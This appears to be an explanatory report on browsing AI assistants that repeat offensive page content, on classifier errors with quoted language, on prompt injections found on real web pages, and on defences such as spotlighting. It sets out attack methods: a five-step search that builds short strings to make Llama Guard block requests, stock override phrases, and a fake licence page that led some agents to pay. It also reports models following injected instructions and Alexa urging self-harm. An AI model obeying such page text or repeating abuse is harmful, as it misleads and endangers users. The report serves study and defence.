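If one commenter on the soup recipe page calls another an offensive name, the assistant could repeat the name without any injected instruction, because the user might ask it to summarize the comments, translate them or read them aloud. A filter for offensive words would detect the name, but detecting it doesn't show whether the answer should include it.

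### Using a word and mentioning it

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between use and mention with the word "bananas". "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" and a report that Dan said "bananas" both mention it. The paper borrows a definition from earlier work in linguistics, in which a word is mentioned when it refers to a property of the word itself, such as its spelling or who said it.

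The commenter on the recipe page used the offensive name. An assistant that attributes the name to the commenter only mentions it. But a summary can easily omit the attribution. If one commenter called another a fool for adding too much cumin, and the assistant writes that a fool added too much cumin, it has used the insult itself.

Mentioning an offensive word, rather than using it, isn't always acceptable. Gligorić and colleagues note that people disagree about whether anyone should mention certain slurs, especially when a non-derogatory alternative exists.

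Like a blocklist, a classifier that relies heavily on individual words can't represent any of this. It learns from examples people have labelled, and if a word appears mostly in abusive examples, it raises the score wherever it occurs. Gligorić and colleagues think the usual way of collecting examples contributes to the problem. Researchers often search for keywords associated with harmful content, then ask annotators whether each text contains hateful or rude language. A quotation of a hateful remark does contain hateful language, so an annotator can reasonably label it hateful.

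### Assistants that repeated what they found

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot. Tay repeated sentences on request, and some users asked it to repeat offensive ones. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, within hours the account began parroting racially and politically charged conversations and ultimately generating its own. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account after more than 96,000 tweets and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

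In the repeated tweets, Tay copied words that users had supplied and asked it to repeat. No web page was involved. Tay presumably learned to generate its other posts from what users wrote to it, but Microsoft didn't explain how in its statement that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Removing the repeat function would have stopped the copying but not necessarily the other posts.

A 2019 case is closer to what a browsing assistant does. Danni Morritt, a British woman, asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa about the cardiac cycle. Alexa told her that the heartbeat was the worst process in the human body and bad for the planet, and urged her to kill herself. The Washington Times (2019) found identical wording in the revision history of Wikipedia's article on the cardiac cycle. Somebody had added it in June 2019, and it was gone within hours. British tabloids reported the incident in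 December. Unless Morritt waited months to tell anyone, Alexa was probably reading from an old copy of the article, although the newspaper doesn't say so.

This was copying, even though the passage ended in a command. The vandal addressed the command to human readers, and Alexa read it aloud as part of an encyclopedia entry without carrying it out. An injection detector might have flagged the passage because it was worded as an order, but only by luck, since the passage wasn't an injection.

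Alexa copied something dangerous again in 2021, when a ten-year-old girl asked it for a "challenge". The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* reports that it suggested a stunt with a coin and a live plug, after saying that it had found this on the web. Strictly speaking, Alexa was only mentioning the stunt, since it was reporting what a website said, but a child who has asked for a challenge will probably hear a suggestion.

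Sometimes a page mentions a false claim in order to debunk it, and the assistant repeats the claim as fact. In October 2024 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2024) found that Alexa was giving users false claims that Full Fact had debunked, and naming Full Fact as the source. When asked whether the recent northern lights were natural, Alexa cited Full Fact's website and said that a research facility in Alaska had generated them. It also said that members of Parliament could claim £50 for breakfast.

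Full Fact's pages open with one box for the claim and another for the verdict, both labelled in a standard format called ClaimReview so that software can identify them. Full Fact suspects that Alexa read the claim and left out the verdict. Alexa didn't always do this, and correctly said that Nurofen tablets don't contain graphene oxide. Google Assistant gave the same wrong answer about the northern lights when Full Fact asked it what Full Fact's website said about them.

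Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* also describes a false answer credited to another fact-checker, VERA Files in the Philippines. Amazon told Full Fact that such answers had been "pulled out of context from their sources".

These claims were false rather than offensive, but a page that debunks a racist claim can have the same layout. An assistant that made this mistake would state the racist claim and attribute it to the people who rejected it.

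A language model that reads the whole page would probably detect that the claim has been debunked, but it can't if its software passes on only the part containing the claim. The documentation chatbot that answered as a gerbil received only the passages that best matched the question, and a debunked claim may match a question better than the explanation of why it is wrong.

### How often classifiers mistake a quotation for abuse

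Gligorić and colleagues measured the opposite mistake, in which software treats a mention as a use. They looked for it in counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate or misinformation. These replies often repeat part of what they oppose. In one of their examples, a post describes a COVID vaccine as an experimental gene therapy, and the reply says that this is inaccurate. A good misinformation filter would flag the post and allow the reply.

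The researchers compared 1,826 pairs, each made up of a harmful statement and a reply to it, and found that the longest run of shared words averaged 3.44 words. They then asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake in 7 and 8 percent of those replies, respectively, but it mistook half of the real misinformation for mention.

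A second test measured how well the same models and several existing classifiers detected hate speech. Perspective, which appears three times in the table, is a service that scores online comments for qualities such as toxicity.

| Classifier | Counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |
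| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Perspective's insult score rarely censored counterspeech, but it also missed most of the hate speech, so its low false alarm rate is unimpressive. GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but the margins of error are wide. Its false alarm rate is 8.9 percent plus or minus 5, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 90 statements of each kind.

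When GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use, it wrongly flagged the reply as hate or misinformation 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent when it recognised the mention. This fits the view that confusing use and mention causes the false alarms, but some replies may just be hard to read, which would produce both errors without one causing the other.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of the replies to hate against Jewish people, compared with 1.2 percent of the replies to hate against women. A filter like this would interfere more with people who defend some groups than with people who defend others.

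GPT-4 flagged counterspeech more often when it contained quotation marks, even though they normally show that the words are someone else's. For hate speech, the rates were 28.6 percent with quotation marks and 7.2 percent without, but these figures are shaky because 28.6 percent would be two statements out of seven. For misinformation, the rates were 25 percent and 9.8 percent, a statistically significant difference. Gligorić and colleagues expected this result because people tend to quote the worst language word for word. An assistant that puts a commenter's insult in quotation marks may therefore still set off the filter.

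GPT-4 wrongly flagged less counterspeech when the researchers improved its prompt. They defined use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, added examples, and asked it to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 percent.

GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might need less help. But a large model takes time to reason about every passage, so a developer who wants to stream answers quickly may prefer a smaller classifier that doesn't reason.

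Small error rates also add up over a long page. Suppose a page contains $n$ pieces of counterspeech, and the software checks each one separately and rejects the whole page if the filter flags any of them. If the false alarm rate is $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting the page is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At GPT-4's original error rate of 8.9 percent, a page split into ten pieces has about a 61 percent chance of at least one error. With the improved prompt, the chance is about 14 percent. Both figures are likely to be too high, because the ten pieces are on one subject and real errors would probably cluster. Still, a filter that looks quite accurate on single comments could reject many pages written to oppose hate.

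### OpenAI's rules on transforming text

The model's training also affects whether it repeats an insult. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and a model can fall short of it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats swearing fairly leniently. The February version includes guidelines, which the context can override without an explicit request. In its example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing. The October version keeps this structure and distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. By the same reasoning, a user who asks for the exact words of a quarrel in the comments has presumably accepted some bad language. The commenters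 can't make that choice for the user, since text from a page ranks below all instructions.

A separate rule covers transforming existing text, for example by translating or summarising it. According to thezvi's summary of the February rules in the blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model must not produce sexual content involving minors, even by transforming text that the user provided. It may transform "restricted" content, which covers dangerous information and sensitive personal data. Insults belong to neither group, but it would be strange to forbid the model to translate a rude comment when it may translate a document that contains dangerous information.

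These rules probably still apply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and none of the changes they describe concerns transformation. They also mention minor edits without details, so the wording may have changed slightly.

Other updates could affect how the model handles an offensive comment. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced its earlier refusal style with "safe completion", which it expects to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. Under this approach, a model might summarise the quarrel and say that it has left out a slur, instead of refusing to discuss the comments. In December 2025, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including less exposure to potentially harmful content. The model could therefore reasonably give a fifteen-year-old a milder summary of the same page than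 it gives an adult.

It's less clear how the rules treat text that the assistant fetched. In thezvi's summary, the ban on transforming sexual content involving minors refers to content that the user provided. That plainly covers a comment the user pastes into the chat. It's doubtful whether it covers a comment far down a page whose address the user typed, and more doubtful still if the assistant found the page through its own search. Neither the summary nor OpenAI's list of changes distinguishes between these cases.

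The distinction matters because one good argument for allowing transformation is that the user already has the text. Someone who pastes in a threatening message and asks what it means has already seen it, so a translation exposes them to little that is new. But a user who asks how long to boil lentils may not know that the page contains a quarrel. An insult in the answer is new to that user, much as if the assistant had written it.

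Mischievous users can also exploit a chatbot that is allowed to transform text they supply. They can write an offensive sentence, ask the chatbot to translate or copy it, and publish the result as something the chatbot wrote. Tay's repeat function allowed the simplest version of this. With a browsing assistant, the user can put the sentence on a web page first, so that the only request visible in the screenshot is an innocent one for a summary.

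### Pages that provoke a refusal

Anyone who wants an assistant to refuse can exploit a filter's false alarms. A site owner who objects to AI summaries could add text that a safety filter forbids, hoping the filter will reject the whole page. A commenter could do the same to someone else's site. This attack needn't be a prompt injection, because the text can trigger a classifier without the model following any instruction.

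Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attacks of this kind, though not through web pages. Their attacker changes the template, the fixed text that an application adds to each user request. If $m_u$ is a harmless request, $m_t$ the template, $g$ the attacker's change and $\oplus$ the joining of two texts, the attacker wants

$$f(m_u \oplus m_t)=0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(m_u \oplus g(m_t))=1$$

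for every harmless request. Here $f$ is the safeguard, which returns 1 for unsafe text and 0 for safe text. The request itself stays harmless, but the safeguard now rejects it.

An attacker could simply paste an obviously harmful request into the template, but anyone who looked at the template would notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore started with a harmful text and let an algorithm shorten and disguise it:

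1. The algorithm adds the text to a varied set of harmless requests, at different positions.
2. It replaces some tokens, using the GCG search to find replacements that make the safeguard more likely to answer "unsafe".
3. It deletes tokens that receive little of the model's attention.
4. It keeps the candidate with the best score, which rewards blocked requests and penalises length and similarity to the original harmful text.
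5. It repeats the process from step 2.

The attack text can be a short string of word fragments that means little to a person but still triggers the safeguard. Zhang and colleagues used strings of about 30 characters to make Llama Guard 3, one of Meta's classifiers, block more than 97 percent of user requests. Finding these strings required the classifier's parameters, which Meta publishes. The researchers also designed a version for attackers who can only send queries and see the replies. It changes, deletes and rearranges whole words, and keeps the edits that work.

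The 97 percent figure shouldn't be applied to web pages. The researchers assumed that the attacker could alter text on the user's device, perhaps through a software vulnerability, and tested user prompts of 100 to 3,000 characters. An average web page is longer than that, so a 30-character string would be a much smaller part of the classifier's input. On the other hand, a site owner can use longer and openly objectionable text, because nobody inspects white text on a white background.

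The attack also depends on whether the software checks pages. An assistant whose input filter reads only the user's message would pass the forbidden text to the model, which might ignore it or refuse. An assistant that checks every fetched page is better protected against some injected instructions, but strangers can block the page by adding forbidden text to it. In the worst case, one comment could stop every user of that assistant from getting the soup recipe.

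Those users would probably see only a refusal. They might conclude that the site was dangerous, or that the chatbot wouldn't discuss lentils. If the chatbot told them that hidden text on the page had triggered a filter, they would at least know what caused the refusal.

The software could also check the page in pieces and remove only the offending passage. The recipe would stay, and the attacker would gain very little. But checking in pieces makes it harder to tell when a page is only mentioning offensive words. If a page quotes a hateful remark in one paragraph and condemns it in the next, a filter that checks each paragraph separately judges the quotation without the condemnation. It may then delete the quotation and leave the model with a condemnation of a remark it can't read.

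### Blocking quotations or repeating abuse

How much harmless material a filter blocks depends on what passes through it as well as on its error rates. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 answers that contain hateful language. In 900 of them it is only reporting what a page says, and in 100 it is being hateful itself. If the output filter made errors at the rates GPT-4 did in the hate speech test, it would wrongly block about 80 of the 900 reports and correctly block 80 of the 100 hateful answers. The share of its blocks that were correct would be

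$$\frac{80}{80+80}=50\%$$

With the improved prompt, the filter would wrongly block 14 reports and catch 78 hateful answers, so about 85 percent of its blocks would be correct. The split of 900 reports and 100 hateful answers is invented, and the rates come from counterspeech instead of summaries. If 900 of the answers were hateful and only 100 were reports, almost 99 percent of even the original filter's blocks would be correct. An assistant that mainly summarises other people's pages probably produces far more reports than hateful answers, so a filter that performs well on a social network could be a poor choice for it.

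The two kinds of error harm different people. When a filter blocks quotations, someone who has received a message in a foreign language can't find out whether it is a threat, and a blind user who has a page read aloud gets less of it than a sighted reader. Gligorić and colleagues list journalism, education, court proceedings and personal testimony among the settings where people need to quote harmful language. When an assistant repeats abuse freely, it harms users who didn't expect it, and also the person the insult was aimed at, because the insult reaches more people.

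Paraphrasing often lets an assistant report what a page says without repeating its offensive words. If a user asks what commenters thought of a recipe, the assistant can say that most liked it and that two argued about the cumin and insulted each other. Few users would miss the exact words. But a paraphrase doesn't help a user who asks for a translation of the insult, so what the assistant should write depends on the request. An output filter that checks only the answer can't take the request into account.

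A developer could give the filter the user's request and the page along with the answer, so that the filter could check whether the insult appears on the page and whether the user asked for it. But this would also expose the filter to any injected instructions on the page.

Attackers can also exploit a filter's tolerance for quotation. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use mentioned language to hide what they mean. An attacker who controls a page could write an abusive comment about its readers, then inject an instruction for the assistant to quote that comment in every summary. The summary would contain a real, correctly attributed quotation, and a filter that had learned to allow quotations might well let it through.

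## How common are such instructions on real pages, and what do they ask for?

Researchers who search real web pages for injected instructions mostly find jokes, advertising and complaints about AI companies. They have found thousands of such instructions, on a very small share of the web's pages. None of the main surveys lists abusing the user as an aim. The survey by Khodayari and colleagues is the largest and gives the best basis for estimating how common the instructions are.

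### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one site). Running a detection model over every page would have cost too much, so they searched for stock phrases, such as ones telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They collected these phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then added variants with synonyms, which brought the total to 3,963.

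The search produced 27,860 matches. Another 3,346 came from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for servers and can find sites that nobody links to. Many of the 31,206 matches were in tutorials and articles about prompt injection, which mention the phrases without addressing them to a model. Two reviewers separated the instructions from the discussions and kept 15,387 matches, on 11,722 pages.

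The reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and surroundings instead of reading each one separately, and they accepted every match in a response header as genuine. This blanket rule seems reasonable, since hardly anyone would put a tutorial in a header, but the reviewers confirmed just over half of the total this way.

Only the Common Crawl matches can give a rate, because the team had searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages with these phrases. Common Crawl contained 12,075 of the confirmed instructions, on 9,676 pages:

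$$\frac{9{,}676}{1.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 8 \text{ pages per million}$$

About one page in 124,000 contained injected instructions, as did 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or one in 87,000. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the 100,000th, so a user who keeps to well-known sites would probably meet fewer injected instructions than average. However, rates for job listings, shopping and web hosting were higher even on some popular domains.

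Few people seem to have written their own instructions. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions into 363 templates, with those in the same template differing only in details such as the subject of a story. Of these templates, 54 cover 95 percent of all instances. The most common, with 3,504 instances, is a request for random numbers.

Another template, an instruction to return a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. Nearly as many, 1,017, send an instruction in a header named X-LLM. These are probably the same sites, and a single company or piece of server software could be responsible for all of them. The number of hosts is therefore a poor guide to how many people decided to add these instructions.

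Site operators were responsible for 80.6 percent of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6 percent were in material that outsiders publish on a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 instructions, or 1.8 percent, were in comments, forum posts and similar posts.

### What the instructions ask for

Two researchers read the instructions, grouped by similar meaning, and identified six categories of aim. An instruction could belong to more than one category, so the category counts add up to more than 15,387.

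| Aim | What the instruction typically tells the model to do | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Return random numbers, repeat a word endlessly, delete files | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | Leave the site's text or personal details out of training data | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Identifying bots | Put a giveaway phrase in a form or job application | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
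| Unclear | Drop its task and do something else, for no evident purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Reputation | Praise a product, cite the page, recommend a job candidate | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Data theft | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions are silly. One page asks for the word "cabbage" five million times. Another, in the data protection category, asks for a warning about the ethical use of AI followed by pictures made of keyboard characters. The instructions on web pages mainly target crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect text in bulk, rather than chatbots answering a reader's question. The main exception is instructions about reputation, which mostly target AI search engines that might recommend a business.

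None of the six categories is offensive output. The paper labels disruption, reputation and data theft "offensive", but only in the sense that whoever wrote the page is attacking rather than defending. A reader who skims the table could wrongly conclude that thousands of pages try to make chatbots swear.

The closest match to a request for abuse is constraint removal, a subcategory of disruption, with 32 instances on eight pages at five hosts. In a published example, the page tells the model that it has become a virtual character unrestricted by guidelines or morals. This might lead to abuse, although the page doesn't request any. Giardina's Sydney page worked similarly, describing a situation without specifying what the chatbot should say.

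Khodayari and colleagues also find "jailbreak framing", meaning language that removes restrictions or switches on an unrestricted mode, in 43 percent of the instructions. But this wording doesn't show what the site owner wants. About 60 percent of the instructions with such language ask for garbage, such as random numbers, and a site owner who asks for that isn't trying to get past a filter on hate speech.

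### What a search for stock phrases misses

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, and the number of instructions they missed is unknown. They could have missed instructions in languages other than English, instructions in disguised spelling, text inside images, and any wording not on their list of 3,963 phrases. A polite request that AI assistants answer in rhyme, for example, might contain none of those phrases.

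The search terms also biased the sample toward blunt instructions. Many of them were orders to disregard earlier instructions, so the search would mostly have missed subtle persuasion. This weakens the paper's inference that subtle persuasion is unusual, which is based on its finding that 99 percent of the collected instructions try to replace the model's task outright.

Google, which has also scanned the Common Crawl archive, notes that it leaves out sites that require a login or block crawlers, and so lacks most social media. The archive includes comments from ordinary blogs and forums, but few from the places where strangers insult one another most.

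How long the instructions last is also uncertain. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages and found that 65.8 percent of the copies archived a year earlier already contained an injected instruction. They conclude that the practice is durable, but they began with pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, which leaves out every page whose owner had removed one before then. When they reloaded pages in January 2026 to check instructions in ordinary page elements, 34 percent of those instructions were gone, some because a job advertisement had expired or a form had changed. Instructions in headers may well last longer, because few people look at them.

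### How often models comply

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by drawing 100 different ones at random, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in each of four representations and inspected all 5,200 answers. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6 percent.

| Page representation | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer | Followed it, as a share of usable answers |
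|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Structured snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The last column corrects for runs in which a long page overflowed the model's context window, by dividing the compliance rate $c$ by the share of runs that didn't fail:

$$\frac{c}{1-e}$$

where $e$ is the failure rate. Plain text still comes out worst by a wide margin.

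This correction assumes that the failed runs would have complied at the same rate as the others. That rate is probably too low, because small models failed most on long pages and also follow injected instructions most often. If every failed HTML run had instead followed the instruction at the small models' plain-text rate of 8.0 percent, the HTML figure would rise to $1.1 + 0.203 \times 8.0 \approx 2.7$ percent, which is still below 3.9. Overflow therefore makes the advantage of HTML look larger than it is, but doesn't seem to account for all of it. The snapshot results support this, since the snapshot rarely caused failures and still had a compliance rate of 1.1 percent.

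The plain-text figure may be too low. When the model received pages as plain text, it never saw any of the 100 instructions that came from headers or comments. Many of the instructions also call for actions that a model writing a summary can't take, such as deleting its training data.

Compliance also varied with the kind of model.

| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the instruction |
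|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, 8 to 70 billion | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, 70 billion and over | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The closed models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a small model from ByteDance. On plain text, small models complied in 8.0 percent of runs, and the other three groups in 2.4 to 3.4 percent. Large models did slightly worse than medium ones, so size isn't the whole explanation, but the difference is 14 runs against 12, from groups of unequal size, and I wouldn't conclude much from it.

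Models pointed out the injected instruction in 838 runs and still followed it in six of them (0.7 percent), for example by giving the requested output together with a warning about the page. When they pointed out nothing, they followed the instruction in about 2 percent of usable answers. Noticing the instruction may help, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because small models seldom notice instructions and often follow them, possibly for other reasons. A warning would be little use if the model still printed an insult.

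Put together, prevalence and compliance give a rough idea of the risk from a random page. If an assistant picked pages blindly from Common Crawl and read them as plain text, the chance that any one page would change its answer would be about

$$\frac{8}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.039 \approx \frac{1}{3{,}200{,}000}$$

Real users don't choose pages at random, the count of instructions is a lower bound, and the test measured summaries by bare models rather than the behaviour of finished products. Still, the figure covers every kind of injected instruction, most of which are requests for nonsense. The figure for instructions to be offensive would be even smaller.

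### Google's scan and the rise of 32 percent

In April 2026 Google published its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Its researchers also began by searching for stock phrases. They then had Gemini, Google's model, classify each suspicious passage as relevant to the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results. This filters out tutorials on prompt injection with little human effort, but an instruction that Gemini misclassified as relevant would presumably never reach a reviewer.

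Google describes pranks, attempts to guide AI summaries, advertising aimed at AI search, attempts to keep AI agents away, and small numbers of instructions to steal data or delete files. One site tried to lure AI agents to a page that streams endless text. The instructions to steal or delete looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the more advanced methods that security researchers had published.

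Pranks are the category closest to offensive language. Google gives the example of a hidden instruction to change the assistant's conversational tone, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes it as an order to tweet like a bird. Changing a few words would turn this into an instruction to sneer at the reader. Google has no separate category for that, and might well class a mild case as a harmless prank.

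Between November 2025 and February 2026 the malicious category grew by 32 percent. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest, which is plausible, but it gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google also doesn't say whether the figure allows for changes in the archive's size. The malicious category includes theft and destruction, so its growth doesn't show whether pranks or insults became more common.

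A more recent search looked only at headers. According to ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, Signals Corps examined more than 217 million responses from a 2026 edition of Common Crawl and found nearly 8,000 sites sending headers meant for AI systems. Some tried to manipulate the model, for instance by telling it to answer "meow". This count doesn't show a fivefold rise from the 1,648 hosts that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed had injected instructions in headers, because a header can address AI systems without telling them to disregard anything. One of the stranger headers came from a research project that sets traps for AI agents, so searches like this also pick up other researchers' work.

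### Reports from companies that sell protection

Three security companies, Palo Alto Networks (whose research team is Unit 42), Forcepoint and Zscaler, describe more dangerous instructions. All three sell protection against these attacks and advertise it in the same articles. Their cases may be accurate, but the companies have a reason to pick alarming ones and to interpret them in an alarming way.

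Unit 42 gives percentages without saying how many pages they are based on. Irrelevant output is the most common aim, at 28.6 percent, followed by data destruction at 14.2 percent. Unit 42 puts bypassing AI content moderation at 9.5 percent in its text but 5.5 percent in its chart. The text is probably right, because the chart's figures add up to almost 100 percent if 5.5 is replaced with 9.5.

Instructions meant to get an advertisement past an AI moderator differ from attacks on filters for offensive language. In the leading example, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, a page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The scammer wanted to get the page past a moderator, not to change what a chatbot might say to its user. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this has worked on a real advertising checker.

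Some site owners try to trigger an assistant's safety filters so that it refuses to process their page. Unit 42 lists this as one method of restricting AI access, which it identifies as the purpose of 8.1 percent of the instructions it found on real pages. It doesn't report what share of that 8.1 percent uses this method.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Forcepoint researcher Sewani describes a comment in one page's code that contains a request for a generic refusal message and a string that looks like an Anthropic code for triggering a refusal. Sewani thinks the string is an imitation. The other cases include a fake order to delete backups, a request for a $5,000 payment, and a donation link.

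Sewani sometimes infers bad intent where the evidence also fits a harmless explanation. One page has a notice saying that the copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about it, with an instruction to write a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls this a sophisticated denial-of-service attack, but it could equally be the work of a blogger who dislikes chatbots. Another page contains a request for a secret key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag". Players look for a flag in hacking puzzles, so the page may be part of a game. Sewani also suspects that organised tools produced the wording that recurs on several sites, but people copying a joke from one another would produce the same repetition.

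Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the clearest crime. A site posed as the documentation for Python software and told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were for larger amounts than the site requested, so they don't show that the page had deceived anyone.

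The count of four models out of 26 doesn't measure how often each model would pay, so it isn't an attack success rate. But it is a reminder that the low compliance in the test by Khodayari and colleagues partly reflects crude instructions. A demand for random numbers has nothing to do with summarising a page, whereas buying a key looks like a normal step for an agent trying to install software. An instruction that suits the task is probably harder to recognise as foreign.

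In Zscaler's other case, a fake site claimed to be the official site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 treated the fake site as official when given it alongside other sources that didn't include the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given the fake site alone. When the researchers also supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models made this mistake.

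The reports also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some of them twice. The page with a request for $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's, a site selling running shoes appears in Unit 42's and Zscaler's, and the cabbage request appears in Unit 42's and the academic survey. Even so, the collections differ widely in the share of instructions that are visible. Unit 42 found 37.8 percent of its instructions in plainly visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible ones out of 15,387. What researchers report depends heavily on where they look and what they look for.

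### Why so few pages ask for abuse

The search terms may partly explain why offensive aims are missing, but not fully. Khodayari and colleagues searched for the phrases that open an injected instruction, so they would have found a stock opening followed by a demand for insults, just as they found those followed by demands for random numbers. They would have missed a request for rudeness with no such opening, such as a line that asks AI assistants to be as unpleasant as possible about the cook.

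Poor coverage is a stronger possibility. Pranksters and trolls are presumably the people most likely to want a chatbot to abuse strangers, and they write on social media and in comment sections. Common Crawl lacks most social media posts, and moderators may delete openly abusive comments before a crawler reaches them.

The categories could also conceal a few requests for rude text. More than 2,600 instructions have no clear aim, and 550 on a single host tell the model to say a fixed text that the published template leaves out.

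Even so, lack of incentive seems the most likely reason that instructions to offend are rare. Site operators wrote four fifths of the instructions in Common Crawl, and they gain nothing when an assistant insults their readers. A scammer wants the user's money and so has good reason to keep the assistant polite. A troll would enjoy the result but would hardly ever see it, because the answer appears in another person's private chat. The users who provoked Tay and the remote-work bot got their replies publicly on Twitter within moments. If that attracted them, having more chatbots that read web pages and post their answers publicly could make instructions to offend more common.

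Anyone could check part of this, because Khodayari and colleagues have published the text of their 15,387 instructions, though not the addresses of the pages. There are only 363 templates to read, so one person could spend an afternoon looking through them for requests to insult, threaten or use slurs.

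## How can a browsing assistant be defended?

Injected instructions are rare on real pages, so a defence has to stop them without worsening answers about the many ordinary pages people ask about. Developers can mark a page's text as data, train the model not to follow instructions in it, search the page for instructions and delete them, or limit what the page can influence. Researchers designed most of these defences to prevent theft and unauthorised actions, and they don't always stop a page from making the assistant write a rude summary.

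Test results depend heavily on whether a defence faces a fixed collection of known attacks (a static test) or an adaptive attacker, who keeps changing the text until something gets past it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

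Nasr and colleagues tested injection defences mainly with an automated search. A language model wrote an attack text, received the assistant's response and revised its best attempts, up to 800 times. Most of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated email, calendars and chat, and the injected text is an instruction to do something such as send a message. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In 29 scenarios that both the search and the participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, and at least one participant succeeded in every one.

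### Marking the page as data

The simplest defence is to tell the model in the system prompt not to take instructions from the page. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) found that this made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their alternative, spotlighting, adds a signal to the page's text so that the model can tell where the text came from.

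Spotlighting has three versions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the page. Datamarking replaces every space in the page with an unusual character, so a recipe might begin "Rinse^the^lentils^and^drain^them". The system prompt explains what the character means. Encoding converts the whole page into a code such as Base64, which a capable model can read directly.

Hines and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded 50 to 60 percent of the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1 percent, and encoding to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, 8 percent of attacks got past datamarking and 1.8 percent got past encoding.

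Datamarking didn't make GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at four standard language tests. Encoding did, because the model made mistakes in decoding, but GPT-4 coped well.

This experiment is more relevant to offensive language than most tests of defences, because the attack changed the model's text instead of its actions. But the keyword was harmless, so refusal training would not have blocked it. An instruction to write a slur would have to overcome both spotlighting and refusal training, while an instruction to use a slightly colder tone might only have to overcome spotlighting.

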